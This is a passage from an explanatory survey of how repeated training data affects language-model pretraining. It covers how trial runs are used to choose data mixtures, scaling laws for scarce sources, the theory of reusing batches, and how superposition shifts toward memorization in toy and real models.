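Developers can correct for this by shrinking the source in proportion to the trial run. If the trial has one sixteenth of the tokens, the developer keeps one sixteenth of the source's documents. Both f·D and U_sub fall by a factor of 16, so R_sub stays the same. *MiniMax-01* (2025), a technical report from the developer MiniMax, describes this procedure and reports that the trials then agreed better with much larger runs. Zhou and colleagues tested the procedure separately from the rest of the pipeline.

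For the model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best WikiText share in the full run was 15%. In a matched trial one sixteenth as long, the best share was 5%, an error of 10 percentage points. Without matching, the error was 85 points. The error was also smaller with matching at every other model size except the smallest.

| Parameters | Error without matching | Error with matching |
|---|---|---|
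| 30 million | 0.250 | 0.550 |
| 124 million | 0.650 | 0.200 |
| 345 million | 0.750 | 0.100 |
| 757 million | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.850 | 0.100 |

An error of 0.100 is still sizable when the right answer is 15%, since a mixture chosen from the matched trial would give WikiText a third of the share it should have. In the full-length runs, a 15% share was significantly better than 10%, but not significantly better than 20%.

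The saving in compute is also smaller than it looks in the table. One matched trial uses about 6% of the tokens of the full run. Zhou and colleagues also ran unmatched trials at two lengths, fitted a trend to the best number of passes, and extrapolated it to the full length. For the largest model, this gave an error of 0.090 with about 19% of the tokens. Matching therefore gives a usable answer with about a third of the tokens that extrapolation needs. The extrapolation also accounts for repetition, since it is based on the number of passes and doesn't assume that the share carries over.

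### Why matching fails for the smallest model

At full length, the model with 30 million parameters did best with a 75% share of WikiText, or about 24 passes. In the matched trial, its best share was 20%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of distinct text. The trial used one sixteenth of WikiText, about 7 million tokens, and a model that needs many passes to learn from a source soon learns all it can from a sample that small.

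The same bias is milder in the larger models. The experiments used a second scarce source, 120 million tokens of biomedical abstracts from PubMed, which makes ten combinations of model size and source. In all ten, the shortest matched trial gave the scarce source too small a share.

The whole-corpus results suggest why, because the harm from repetition there grew with z = (R − 1)N/U. Matching keeps R and N fixed but divides U by 16, which makes z 16 times larger, so the trial exaggerates the harm. That law's constants don't apply to a mixture, where the model keeps seeing fresh web text, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

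The bias mattered more when the mixture included both scarce sources. At 757 million parameters, a single matched trial led to a mixture with 85% web text, when 65% was best. Adding a second trial at one eighth of the full length and extrapolating from the two correctly gave 65%.

Chen and colleagues instead leave the trial runs unchanged and cap the number of passes when they solve for the final mixture. The six earlier methods they compare have no such cap. In their test, the uncapped version produced a mixture with five passes over one topic, and capping it at four lowered the average loss on benchmark answers from 0.775 to 0.765 bits per byte. A cap rules out the worst mixtures, but below the cap the regression still assigns a fourth pass the same value as the first. In a trial of 3 billion tokens, a source that the large run would repeat four times may not complete a single pass.

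### How often to repeat a scarce source

Sedova and colleagues tried to predict the best mixture directly. They did more than 2,000 training runs on models with 101 to 805 million parameters, mixing one scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with plentiful generic text. The number of passes over the scarce source that gave the lowest loss on it rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. It was lower for larger models and for larger scarce sources.

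That is far more than the four epochs usually recommended for a whole corpus, because the rest of the mixture is always new. It doesn't justify filling a run with text repeated 20 times. For the 539-million-parameter model with 50 million tokens of German, the best share of German was 1.9% of the training tokens.

Their scaling law builds on the discount that Muennighoff and colleagues used for a whole corpus, but applies it only to the scarce source:

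D_eff = (1 − f)·D + τ·U_sub·[1 + R*·(1 − e^(−(R_sub − 1)/R*))]

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γf.

The first term of D_eff counts the generic tokens in full. The second is the discounted count for the scarce source, and τ is the value of one of its tokens relative to a generic token. The term γf is a penalty that grows with the scarce source's share, f. For a given D and U_sub, raising f adds tokens from the scarce source but displaces generic text, and the law can be used to find the f that best balances the two.

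Ignoring repetition when choosing a mixture can waste most of the training tokens. Sedova and colleagues measured how much sooner the best share would have reached the same loss as the share each law recommended. The median waste was 26% of the training tokens with their law and 88% with a version that counted repeats as fresh text.

The law is less useful for predicting a large model's loss from smaller models. When they fitted it to the first half of training and predicted the second half, it explained 95% of the weighted variation in loss on German, against 78% for the version that ignores repeats. When they fitted it to smaller models and predicted the largest, it explained 65% on German, against 59% for the version that ignores repeats, and 73% against 71% on mathematics. Like the discount for a whole corpus, the law can't predict a rise in loss during a run, although their measured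 curves turn upward once a small source has repeated too often. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) makes this point and adds a term that increases with repetition.

Wang and Kanamori also tested tuning the repeat count on a small model. They fixed the scarce source at 100 million tokens and its share at 80%, so more passes also meant a longer run. On text derived from Wikipedia, the best count they measured fell from 48 passes at 35 million parameters to 32 at 50 million and 24 at 80 million. Before training the large models, they used the small models' full loss curves to draw up a shortlist of three counts. At 520 million parameters, reusing the count that was best at 80 million gave a loss 0.85 nats higher on PubMed and 2.49 nats higher on court decisions than the best count on the shortlist. On both sources, the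 shortlist included the best of the seven counts they tested.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, found the opposite trend in their main experiments, where the training tokens and the scarce source both grew in proportion to the model. The best number of passes over the scarce source rose slightly with model size. It was about five to six for mathematics, four to five for code, and three to four for Wikipedia and medical text. When they kept the amount of data fixed, the best number fell with model size. As with whole-corpus repetition, the trend depends on whether the data grows with the model.

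Li and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate earlier in a run makes the loss start rising after fewer passes. Sedova and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after a short warmup, so their figure of 15 to 20 passes may be too high for a developer who lowers it during training.

### What a small experiment has to match

Suppose the planned run has 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, and a source with 1 billion unique tokens has a 10% share. A trial with one sixteenth of the tokens could take any of these forms:

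| Design | Parameters | Unique tokens in source | Passes | Unique source tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned run | 8 billion | 1 billion | 16 | 0.125 |
| Shorter run | 8 billion | 1 billion | 1 | 0.125 |
| Shorter run, smaller source | 8 billion | 62.5 million | 16 | 0.008 |
| Shorter run, smaller source and model | 500 million | 62.5 million | 16 | 0.125 |

The last design matches both columns on the right and needs the least compute. Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes for a small model was a little too low for a larger one, which suggests that the design's errors are mild and on the cautious side. They tested only up to seven passes, with one repeated source at a time and more than 100 training tokens per parameter. Nobody has yet compared this design with that of Zhou and colleagues on the same target run. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data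 Curation?* (2025) covers only single-epoch training and describes how to subsample correctly for several epochs as an open problem.

The same reasoning applies to any small experiment that stands in for a run with repeated data. If the large model will train on a document 16 times, a small experiment that uses it only once tests a different condition. Researchers should at least report the number of exposures and the amount of unique text per parameter alongside the model size.

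Trial runs should also measure the loss on held-out text from the repeated source. When Li and colleagues replaced unique mathematical text with repeated text, the loss on news and scientific papers hardly changed. When they did the same with Wikipedia, the loss on held-out Wikipedia text clearly rose after more than two passes. An average over many domains could easily hide this increase.

All of these studies measure loss in models of at most about 1.2 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues did not check whether the best mixture for loss is also best on downstream tasks, and none of the studies tested whether matched trials predict memorization, backdoors or other learned behavior. There is reason to doubt that they predict memorization. If a trial uses one sixteenth of the source, a model of the same size sees each document equally often but has far less text to memorize. The trial model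 may therefore recall each document better than the final model would, even if the trial identifies the right mixture.

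## Learning theory: what a second look at the data changes

Two runs can end at nearly the same held-out loss even if the networks learned in different ways. Learning theory studies how networks learn, including which functions they can find and how many examples they need. Fresh and repeated data give surprisingly similar results on image classification, but vastly different results on some artificial problems, where training on repeated data often works better.

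### Where the two kinds of training agree

The textbook account of test error adds the training error to the gap between training and test error. This explains little about a network that fits its training set perfectly, because the training error is then zero and the gap is the whole test error. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, split the test error differently:

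test error(f_t) = test error(f_t^fresh) + [test error(f_t) − test error(f_t^fresh)].

Here f_t is a network trained for t steps on a finite training set that it sees repeatedly, and f_t^fresh is the same network trained for t steps with a new batch at every step. The first term depends only on how fast the network learns from unlimited data. The bracketed term, called the bootstrap error, is the effect of reusing data. This is the compute-matched comparison again, with classification error in place of loss.

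Measuring both terms required far more images than CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labeled pictures, contains, so they used an image generator to produce 6 million similar ones. They trained one copy of each network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and another on 5 million in a single pass. They then compared the copies by soft error, one minus the probability assigned to the correct label. The two copies' scores were very close for standard architectures and often within 3% for 500 randomly drawn convolutional networks.

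They also tested networks that had to tell hunting dogs from birds in real photographs. The repeated run used 10,000 photographs for 120 epochs. The "fresh" run went over 155,000 photographs almost eight times, with random crops and flips to make each repeat look different. This is a weaker test of the claim because the "fresh" run also repeated its data.

If a network's test error is nearly the same with repeated data as with fresh data, we can explain how well it generalizes by how fast it learns from fresh data. A convolutional network and a fully connected one can both reach almost zero training error on the 50,000 pictures, yet the convolutional network does much better on new ones. Nakkiran and colleagues found that it also learns much faster from fresh pictures, and that each network's test error was nearly the same with fresh and repeated data. Its speed on fresh data therefore accounts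 for its advantage, whereas the usual explanation is that training leads it to a better solution among the many that fit the training data.

This agreement holds only under certain conditions. Each comparison stopped when the repeated-data network reached 1% training error, because after that it has almost nothing left to learn while the single-pass network keeps improving. A larger training set mainly postpones this point, though it also narrows the gap between the networks. The gap was wider without data augmentation (random alterations of the images), and it can also be large in linear regression or when double descent occurs during training.

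The choice of measure matters even more for language models. In the same experiments where soft error stayed close, test loss diverged drastically. A network trained until it fits every example gives very high probability to its predictions, including the wrong ones, and confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Since developers judge language models by their loss, they can't assume that the agreement carries over. But 100 epochs on 50,000 pictures is far more repetition than four epochs on a large corpus. Chai and Xiong's finding that a token seen a second time is worth about as much as a fresh one suggests that the gap is small at first for language models too.

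### Gradient noise helps only when data repeats

At each step, the optimizer uses a single batch to estimate the direction that would lower the loss on all the data. Smaller batches give noisier estimates. Many researchers have argued that this noise is useful because it pushes training toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss, and that solutions there tend to generalize better. This is an example of implicit bias, a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from the loss function.

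In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) found this benefit in multi-epoch training but not in a single pass. They varied the batch size for two image classifiers and for GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. The language model's repeated-data runs used about 100 million tokens of web text. They compared runs after equal numbers of steps, so small batches got no credit for using less compute per step. On fresh data, larger batches consistently gave a lower loss. On repeated data, larger batches also led at first, but then they leveled off and the small-batch runs overtook them.

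The repeated-data half of this test has a confound, because at an equal number of steps, training with a batch eight times larger also takes eight times as many passes over a fixed dataset. Vyas and colleagues used early stopping when comparing final losses on web text, which keeps late overfitting from counting against the larger batch but doesn't completely separate the effect of noise from the effect of using up the data sooner.

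The fresh-data result still has two possible explanations. Larger batches might lead the network to a different, better solution, or all batch sizes might follow the same route, with noise only limiting how far some of them get. To tell these apart, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 60% of the run. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 throughout, shifted in time. They also compared the probabilities the models assigned. After the switch, the model differed from a large-batch model at the same loss about as much as two large-batch models with different random starting weights differed from each other. Both results favor a shared route, which they call the "golden path".

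Gradient noise gives little reason to expect a single-pass language model to settle on a simple or robust solution. The common argument that it will, because the noise favors flat regions, becomes more plausible with heavy repetition. Nobody has measured how many epochs that takes for a large language model, and in these experiments the repeated runs tracked the fresh ones for most of training before they separated. Architecture still affects which solution single-pass training reaches, and weight decay still improved results in some of the single-pass runs.

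Mini-batch noise can affect the weights even when it doesn't change the loss. In *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, Cattaneo and Shigida (2026) study Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, which averages gradients over recent steps. They show that the amount of noise changes which averaging settings lead to flatter regions of the loss surface, and their experiments support this both under overfitting and in single-epoch pretraining. Flatness can matter after a single pass because it is related to how well a model keeps its performance through later fine-tuning or compression to lower numerical precision. The finding of Vyas and colleagues therefore holds for loss and predictions on similar data, but may not hold for performance after fine-tuning or compression.

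### What a single pass finds slowly

The clearest differences between the two regimes come from a problem simple enough for proofs. The input x is a list of d independent random numbers from a normal distribution. The label depends on x only through its component z along one hidden direction θ:

y = g(z), with z = ⟨x, θ⟩.

The network has to find θ. A neuron with random initial weights has an overlap m with θ of only about 1/√d, where 1 is perfect alignment.

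*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) showed that the number of samples needed to find θ in a single pass depends on one property of g, the information exponent k. When g is written as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, z⁴ − 6z² + 3 and so on), k is the lowest degree among the nonconstant terms in the sum.

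In plain terms, k describes how faint the first clue is. If k = 1, the label tends to rise or fall with z, so even a neuron with no alignment gets pulled toward θ. If k is larger, the average pull is proportional to m^(k−1), which is tiny when m is near zero. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is

- d for k = 1
- d log d for k = 2
- d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3.

With d = 1,000, this gives roughly 1,000 examples for k = 1, 7,000 for k = 2, a million for k = 3 and a billion for k = 4. When k is 2 or more, the initial search uses nearly all of these examples. Once the neuron has a noticeable overlap with θ, it needs only about d more examples to align almost fully.

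### One target, seen once and seen twice

For y = z³ − 3z, k = 3. In a single pass with step size γ, each example raises the overlap m by about γm² on average. It also pushes the weights in random directions unrelated to θ, which lowers the overlap by about γ²dm once the weights are rescaled to their original length. Since m starts at 1/√d, the initial gain exceeds the loss only if γ is below about d^(−3/2). At that step size, the overlap takes about √d/γ = d² steps to become noticeable, and therefore about d² examples, because each step uses a new one.

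Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch are enough, with a number of examples proportional to d. The first step moves the neuron along each training input by an amount proportional to that input's label. On average this brings it no closer to θ, because the label and z are uncorrelated:

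E[yz] = E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0.

But the step leaves a trace of each example in the weights. When the same input comes back, the neuron's response to it includes that trace, and therefore depends on the label. The trace is large enough to matter because the input has a squared length of about d. In the second step, the gradient multiplies the label by the slope of the neuron's activation function at this altered response. The result is no longer simply proportional to y. It generally contains y², y³ and higher powers, and the cube does correlate with z:

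E[y³z] = E[z¹⁰] − 9E[z⁸] + 27E[z⁶] − 27E[z⁴] = 945 − 945 + 405 − 81 = 324.

The second step can therefore move the neuron noticeably toward θ. Dandi and colleagues call the first step "hidden progress" because the overlap with θ is still close to zero after it. In their simulation with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples, two steps on one batch gave a clear overlap, while training on a new batch at every step gave none, even though it used more data.

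In the linear-regression theory of Yan and colleagues, a repeated example is at best about as useful as a new one. Here the value η of a repeated example is far higher, roughly d if training twice on d examples is as effective as training once on d² examples.

Overlap with θ is only the first step in learning the function. In *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) proved that a two-layer network trained on reused batches reaches a small test error on any polynomial g with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also trained a network of 1,024 neurons on the cubic target above. It reached a low test error with about d reused examples, whereas single-pass training had not found θ even with about d².

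### Functions that stay hard

In *Repetita Iuvant*, Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024) studied a variant that takes one example at a time and uses it twice in a row. The training requirements below combine their results with the single-pass theory. The last target is the sign of the product of the input's components along three hidden directions.

| Target | Single pass | Each example used twice |
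|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | d log d | d log d |
| z³ − 3z | d² | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | d log d |
| sign(z₁z₂z₃) | d² | Not close to d |

The fourth-degree target has the same value at z and −z. Every power of the label shares this symmetry, so none of them correlates with z, and two steps on one batch achieve nothing. But some function of the label correlates with z² − 1. That turns the task into a problem with k = 2, which takes about d log d examples instead of d³.

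Reusing data doesn't offer even that benefit for a sparse parity, the sign of a product. The label is always +1 or −1, so its odd powers equal the label, its even powers equal 1, and transforming it adds no information. The general rule uses the generative exponent, the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is at most 2 for every polynomial of a single component, but stays at 3 for this parity.

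A network can learn a hard function more easily when a simple one is added to it. When Arnaboldi and colleagues added z₁² − 1 to the parity, the network first learned the direction of z₁ and then used it to learn the other two directions, taking about d log d steps in total.

### Reuse is one way around the limit

Later work shows that repetition is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for this gain. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, proved that the first of the two steps must be large enough. If it is too small, each example has too little effect on the weights, and training needs as many examples as it would in a single pass.

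They also achieved a similar gain in a single pass. For each new example, their method updates the network's output layer, then uses the updated layer to adjust the first layer. This brings the square of the label into the gradient. On the cubic target, the number of examples needed falls from d² to about d, up to logarithmic factors. The higher number therefore comes from the plain gradient step, not from using each example only once. The limit does seem robust for the plain algorithm, since *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) derives a similar one without the weight rescaling that the original proof used.

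For symmetric targets, using each example twice still leaves a factor of log d in the number of examples needed, and reuse could remove that factor only through many more passes. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*, analyzed training that uses the entire dataset at every step. For y = z², this training still needs about d log d examples under one common loss function. When they capped the quadratic, about d examples were enough, only a factor of log d fewer than the d log d that a single pass still needed.

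### Arithmetic that networks learn only with repeats

The theory covers networks with one or two layers and Gaussian inputs. Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, observed a similar advantage in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They trained models with 22 to 35 million parameters on three mathematical tasks. They kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct examples.

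In one task, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million, and its score was how many of the divisors from 1 to 100 it predicted correctly. In another, it had to multiply two such numbers and give the remainder after division by 67.

| Distinct examples | Divisors correct, after about 1 billion training examples | Accuracy on remainders, after 600 million |
|---|---|---|
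| 5 million | 38 | 3.8% |
| 25 million | 62 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 60 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 37 | 5.4% |
| Unlimited | 27 | 3.0% |

In both tasks, models did best with a moderate number of repeats. They overfitted when they had too few distinct examples. On the remainder task, all 30 models trained on unlimited examples stayed at chance, and 19 models trained on 2 billion examples did no better. Seven of the 25 models trained on 50 million distinct examples reached 99% accuracy. Learning on this task comes in sudden jumps that some runs never make, so the averages don't show how much the runs vary.

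The third task was to compute the eigenvalues of 10-by-10 matrices, the numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. Earlier work had needed eight-layer transformers for this. With repeated examples, four of 30 four-layer models reached 99% accuracy, while none of the five trained on unlimited data learned the task. Five runs are too few to establish a difference by themselves, because all five would fail about half the time even if each had the same 4-in-30 chance of success. The earlier failures of four-layer models make the result more convincing, but the evidence is weaker than for the other tasks.

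Charton and Kempe then tested two-set training, which combines repetition with variety. A small random subset supplies a fixed share of the training examples, and the rest come from a much larger pool. For greatest common divisors, they drew a quarter of the examples from a set of 50,000 and generated the others afresh. In a run of 600 million training examples, a model saw each member of the small set about 3,000 times. Models trained this way learned 67 divisors on average, compared with 25 for models trained only on fresh examples. On the remainder task, 58% of models reached 99% accuracy with a similar mixture, and none did without it.

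The details make this harder to explain. Choosing the repeated examples carefully brought little or no improvement over choosing them at random. Replacing the small set after every 10 to 100 repeats made no difference either, so the model does not need thousands of exposures to the same examples. But the models failed to learn when each batch contained only repeated examples or only fresh ones, rather than a mix of both.

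Hidden progress might explain these results, but nobody has shown that the mechanism is the same. In the proofs, an example returns immediately and the step size is large. In the experiment with 50,000 repeated examples, each one returned after about 200,000 others, or roughly 3,000 steps. Arnaboldi and colleagues argue that the trace of an example should survive until the next epoch if the examples in between are nearly uncorrelated with it, but they prove the result only for consecutive steps. Other explanations are possible, such as the effect in *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), where repetition helps a model learn sooner which tokens to attend to.

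### How much of this applies to language models

Natural text contains accidental repeats, so a model that sees each document once still sees many passages more than once. This narrows the difference between single-pass training and training on repeated data. Dandi and colleagues expect single-pass training on such data to behave like training with reuse. Charton and Kempe likewise suspect that ordinary pretraining already produces the effect they found, because web text and public code contain repeats. If so, the d² requirement for the cubic target is a poor guide to what a single-pass language model can learn, and deliberate repetition would help less than it does on artificial data.

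The measured value of repeated text also suggests that second looks don't regularly make hard patterns in text easy. If they did, a token in its second epoch should be worth much more than a fresh one, but it is worth about the same. An average over all tokens could still hide a few abilities that benefit greatly, much as an average over random number pairs is a poor measure of performance on the rarer divisors. Testing this would require comparing specific abilities in language models trained for the same number of steps on fresh and repeated text, which none of the experiments described here did.

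Charton and Kempe suggest that two-set training might be most useful in fine-tuning, where the data contains fewer accidental repeats. But *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that repeated solutions can leave a model fragile when developers fine-tune it again, a problem that a test taken right after the first round could miss. Using an arithmetic puzzle, the paper compares a model fine-tuned on 6,400 sampled solutions, each used 1.15 times on average, with models fine-tuned for about 7.7 passes over 579 of them.

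## Superposition: features in endless data, data points in finite data

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network has stored in its weights and how it computes with it. One of its central ideas, superposition, comes from experiments with unlimited artificial data. When researchers trained the same kind of network repeatedly on a small dataset, it stored individual training examples instead of general features.

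### Features and directions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, one per neuron, called activations. Researchers treat this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as being written in Arabic script. Researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in this space, and that the arrow extends further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present.

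Features often don't line up with single neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain this. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if the features' directions are nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, because an active feature also slightly activates the features whose directions overlap with its own. If features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference does little harm.

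If superposition is common, researchers can't list what a model represents by going through its neurons one at a time. They first have to recover the directions, which requires knowing what kinds of things the directions represent.

### The 2022 toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show superposition directly. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then has to rebuild the original:

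h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that represents feature i.

Without the ReLU, the network can at best keep the m most important features, where m is its number of hidden dimensions. It stores more than m when it has the ReLU and the features are sparse. For example, given five equally important features and two dimensions, it arranges the five directions as a regular pentagon.

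A worked example shows why this is possible. Each direction has a squared length of 1.447, and each offset is −0.447. If only one feature is active, at full strength, the values before the ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0 for its two neighbors and −1.62 for the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the output matches the input exactly. If two features that aren't neighbors are both active at full strength, both disappear from the output and the feature between them appears at 0.447. The pentagon works well only when features are rarely active together.

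To measure how much room a feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality,

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The numerator is how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator is how much all the features, including this one, overlap with its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself has D = 1. Two features that point in opposite directions each have 1/2, and the corners of a pentagon each have 2/5.

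All of these results came from training on unlimited data. The later toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) also trained on new artificial data at every step, so they had nothing to gain from memorizing an example.

### The same network on a finite dataset

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained this network on a fixed set of T examples. The network compressed n = 10,000 features into m = 2 dimensions, with S = 0.999, so about ten features were active in each example. They also rescaled every example to length 1, which makes memorization easier. Training took 50,000 updates, each on the whole dataset.

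The experiment therefore used every example 50,000 times, however many unique examples the dataset had, so it can't by itself separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having few examples.

With a small dataset, the feature directions looked like a messy scatter. The pattern appeared when Henighan and colleagues plotted the compressed training examples, h_i = WX_i, where X_i is the i-th example. These formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network was using superposition, but for data points instead of features. The dimensionality of a data point has the same form as before:

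D_Xi = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)².

When T = 6, the data points form a hexagon. If its corners are at distance 1 from the center, the squared overlaps of one corner with all six are 1, 1/4, 1/4, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 3. Each data point therefore has a dimensionality of 1/3, or m/T = 2/6. The same calculation gives m/T for any regular polygon, because the T examples share the two dimensions equally.

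A polygon can store many examples if each feature is active in at most one of them. The feature's offset can then be low enough that the ReLU outputs zero unless h points at that example's corner. As T grows, the angle between neighboring corners shrinks, so the corners have to move further from the center to stay distinguishable. This fits the measured lengths, which rose until about T = 30 and then fell.

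With a large dataset, the feature directions were arranged cleanly, with five of the 10,000 features forming a pentagon. The network barely represented the other 9,995. It was again trained on every example 50,000 times, so in this toy model heavy repetition does not by itself make a network store data points when it has plenty of distinct examples.

Between the two extremes, the models represented neither features nor data points cleanly, and test loss rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. Each example has length 1, so a network that outputs only zeros has a test loss of exactly 1. The peak was only slightly higher, at about 1.01. In models with four hidden dimensions, more epochs made the peak higher, and raising weight decay from 0.01 to 1.0 removed it. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* reports a related pattern in language models, with the most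 harm at an intermediate number of repeats.

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter questioned whether storing data points is really a failure to generalize. When there are fewer examples than features, describing the data with T data points fits it just as well as using 10,000 features, and is simpler. One of the paper's authors replied that in this setup only the feature solution does better than chance on new examples, but agreed that this can't be inferred from a small dataset. Calling the polygon a mistake therefore requires knowing how the data was generated.

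### When a network switches to features

Henighan and colleagues published several replications alongside their paper. Adam Jermyn found the same regimes, but his networks began learning features at about T = 20,000 instead of 5,000, and his test loss peaked as high as 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the differences. Marius Hobbhahn used 1,000 features, each active ten times as often, and found the same double descent with datasets a tenth of the size.

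Jermyn then tested two explanations for where the switch happens. If it came when weight decay made the polygon too costly, stronger weight decay should have moved it to smaller datasets, but it did not move. The other explanation is that a network can tell features apart only after it has seen each one several times in different combinations. This fitted better. Networks trained at very different levels of sparsity all began learning features once each feature had appeared about ten times, or

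T(1 − S) ≈ 10.

For S = 0.999, this gives T = 10,000. The two groups' thresholds correspond to 5 and 20 appearances, so the rule is accurate to within about a factor of two. The rule also worked less well in networks with more hidden dimensions.

Under this explanation, the number of *distinct* examples that contain a feature is what matters. Another epoch adds exposures but no new combinations of features. If the same holds in language models, training on one document ten times would not have the same effect as training on ten documents about the same thing.

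### One example repeated five times

Jermyn also repeated single examples inside a larger dataset, a small-scale case of partial repetition. With T = 30,000, the network normally learned five general features. When one example appeared five times, the network stored it in place of one of these features. Two or three copies had no visible effect. When Jermyn repeated more than five different examples, the network stored five of them and no general features.

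He explained the threshold with a rough calculation. Learning a feature helps on every example that contains it, which is about T(1 − S) examples. Memorizing an example with c copies helps c times, with n(1 − S) active features each time. Memorizing is therefore the better use of a direction when

c > T/n,

up to a constant factor. Here T/n is 3, which agrees with the result that three copies did nothing and five did. In further runs, the boundary followed about 0.4 × T/n for larger datasets, but small datasets needed more than T/n copies, and the results were noisy.

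The calculation implies that more copies of an example are needed in a larger dataset before the network memorizes it. It also implies that extra copies of one example raise the benefit of memorizing it relative to the benefit of learning a feature, while an extra epoch, which repeats the whole corpus, raises both by the same factor. Longer training may still matter for other reasons, as the higher peak with more epochs suggests.

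These experiments also gave interpretability researchers a small model of a hidden special case, in which a network represents ordinary features and one hard-coded response to a single input in the same two dimensions. In the LessWrong discussion, the paper's author compared this to a backdoor. Detecting it requires telling the special direction apart from an unusual combination of ordinary features, which is easy to do by eye in two dimensions but hard in thousands.

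### The July 2023 revision

The researchers worried that superposition might not explain the messy middle regime. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, attributes the regime to failed optimization, since training is unusually difficult with only two hidden dimensions. After trying many learning rates, the team found that a memorizing solution had the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which the lowest-loss solution switched abruptly to the feature solution.

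The memorizing solution also changes as the dataset grows. With up to about 1,000 examples, the network stores each one individually. In larger datasets, more examples share features, so the network can't store each one exactly and stores clusters of similar examples instead.

This revision weakens the ten-appearances rule. At 500,000 examples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. The earlier networks that learned features from 10,000 or 20,000 examples had therefore missed solutions with a lower training loss. The switch from memorizing examples to learning features at ten appearances may be specific to one imperfect training procedure, and a network trained with a better optimizer would keep memorizing on larger datasets. A developer who trains for many epochs could then get a lower training loss but less general features.

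### Evidence from image generators

Outside the toy setting, the closest match to the toy results comes from diffusion models, which are trained to remove noise from images and can then generate new ones. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) proved that when a two-layer denoising network has at least as many hidden neurons as well-separated training images, one of its locally best solutions stores each image in the weights of a separate neuron. When there are far more images than neurons, a corresponding solution stores the main patterns of variation in each group of images. In their experiments, a network trained on five photographs of faces stored the photographs, while one trained on 10,000 photographs stored general patterns.

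They also proved a result for a mixed case that resembles Jermyn's. If some images have many identical copies and the rest are varied, the network can store the copied images individually and still learn general patterns from the others.

The theory predicts that a memorized image activates a few neurons very strongly, while a new image activates neurons more evenly. Zhang and colleagues used this difference to detect memorization in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. In a test on 500 memorized and 500 new images, they correctly identified 96% of the memorized ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the new ones. This is good evidence that the two kinds of storage look different inside a large network, although the researchers did not vary how often the generator had seen its training images.

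### Separating memorized text in language models

A language model is probably in more than one of the toy model's regimes at once. Common grammatical patterns appear in millions of documents, while an obscure fact might appear in two. The model would likely learn general features for the patterns and store the obscure fact as something closer to an individual data point.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a gradient of roughly this kind in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They split weight matrices into directions and ranked each by its curvature, which is how sharply the loss bends when the weights change in that direction, averaged over about 20 million tokens. A direction that many texts use has high average curvature, while one that matters for only one memorized passage has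 high curvature for that passage but almost none on average.

They then removed low-curvature components from three layers. Before the edit, the model could complete nearly all of a set of memorized training passages word for word. Afterward, it completed 3.4% of them. On a separate set of famous quotations, the share it completed fell to 16%, compared with 60% under a competing method that requires examples of memorized text.

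| Task | Share of original score left after the edit |
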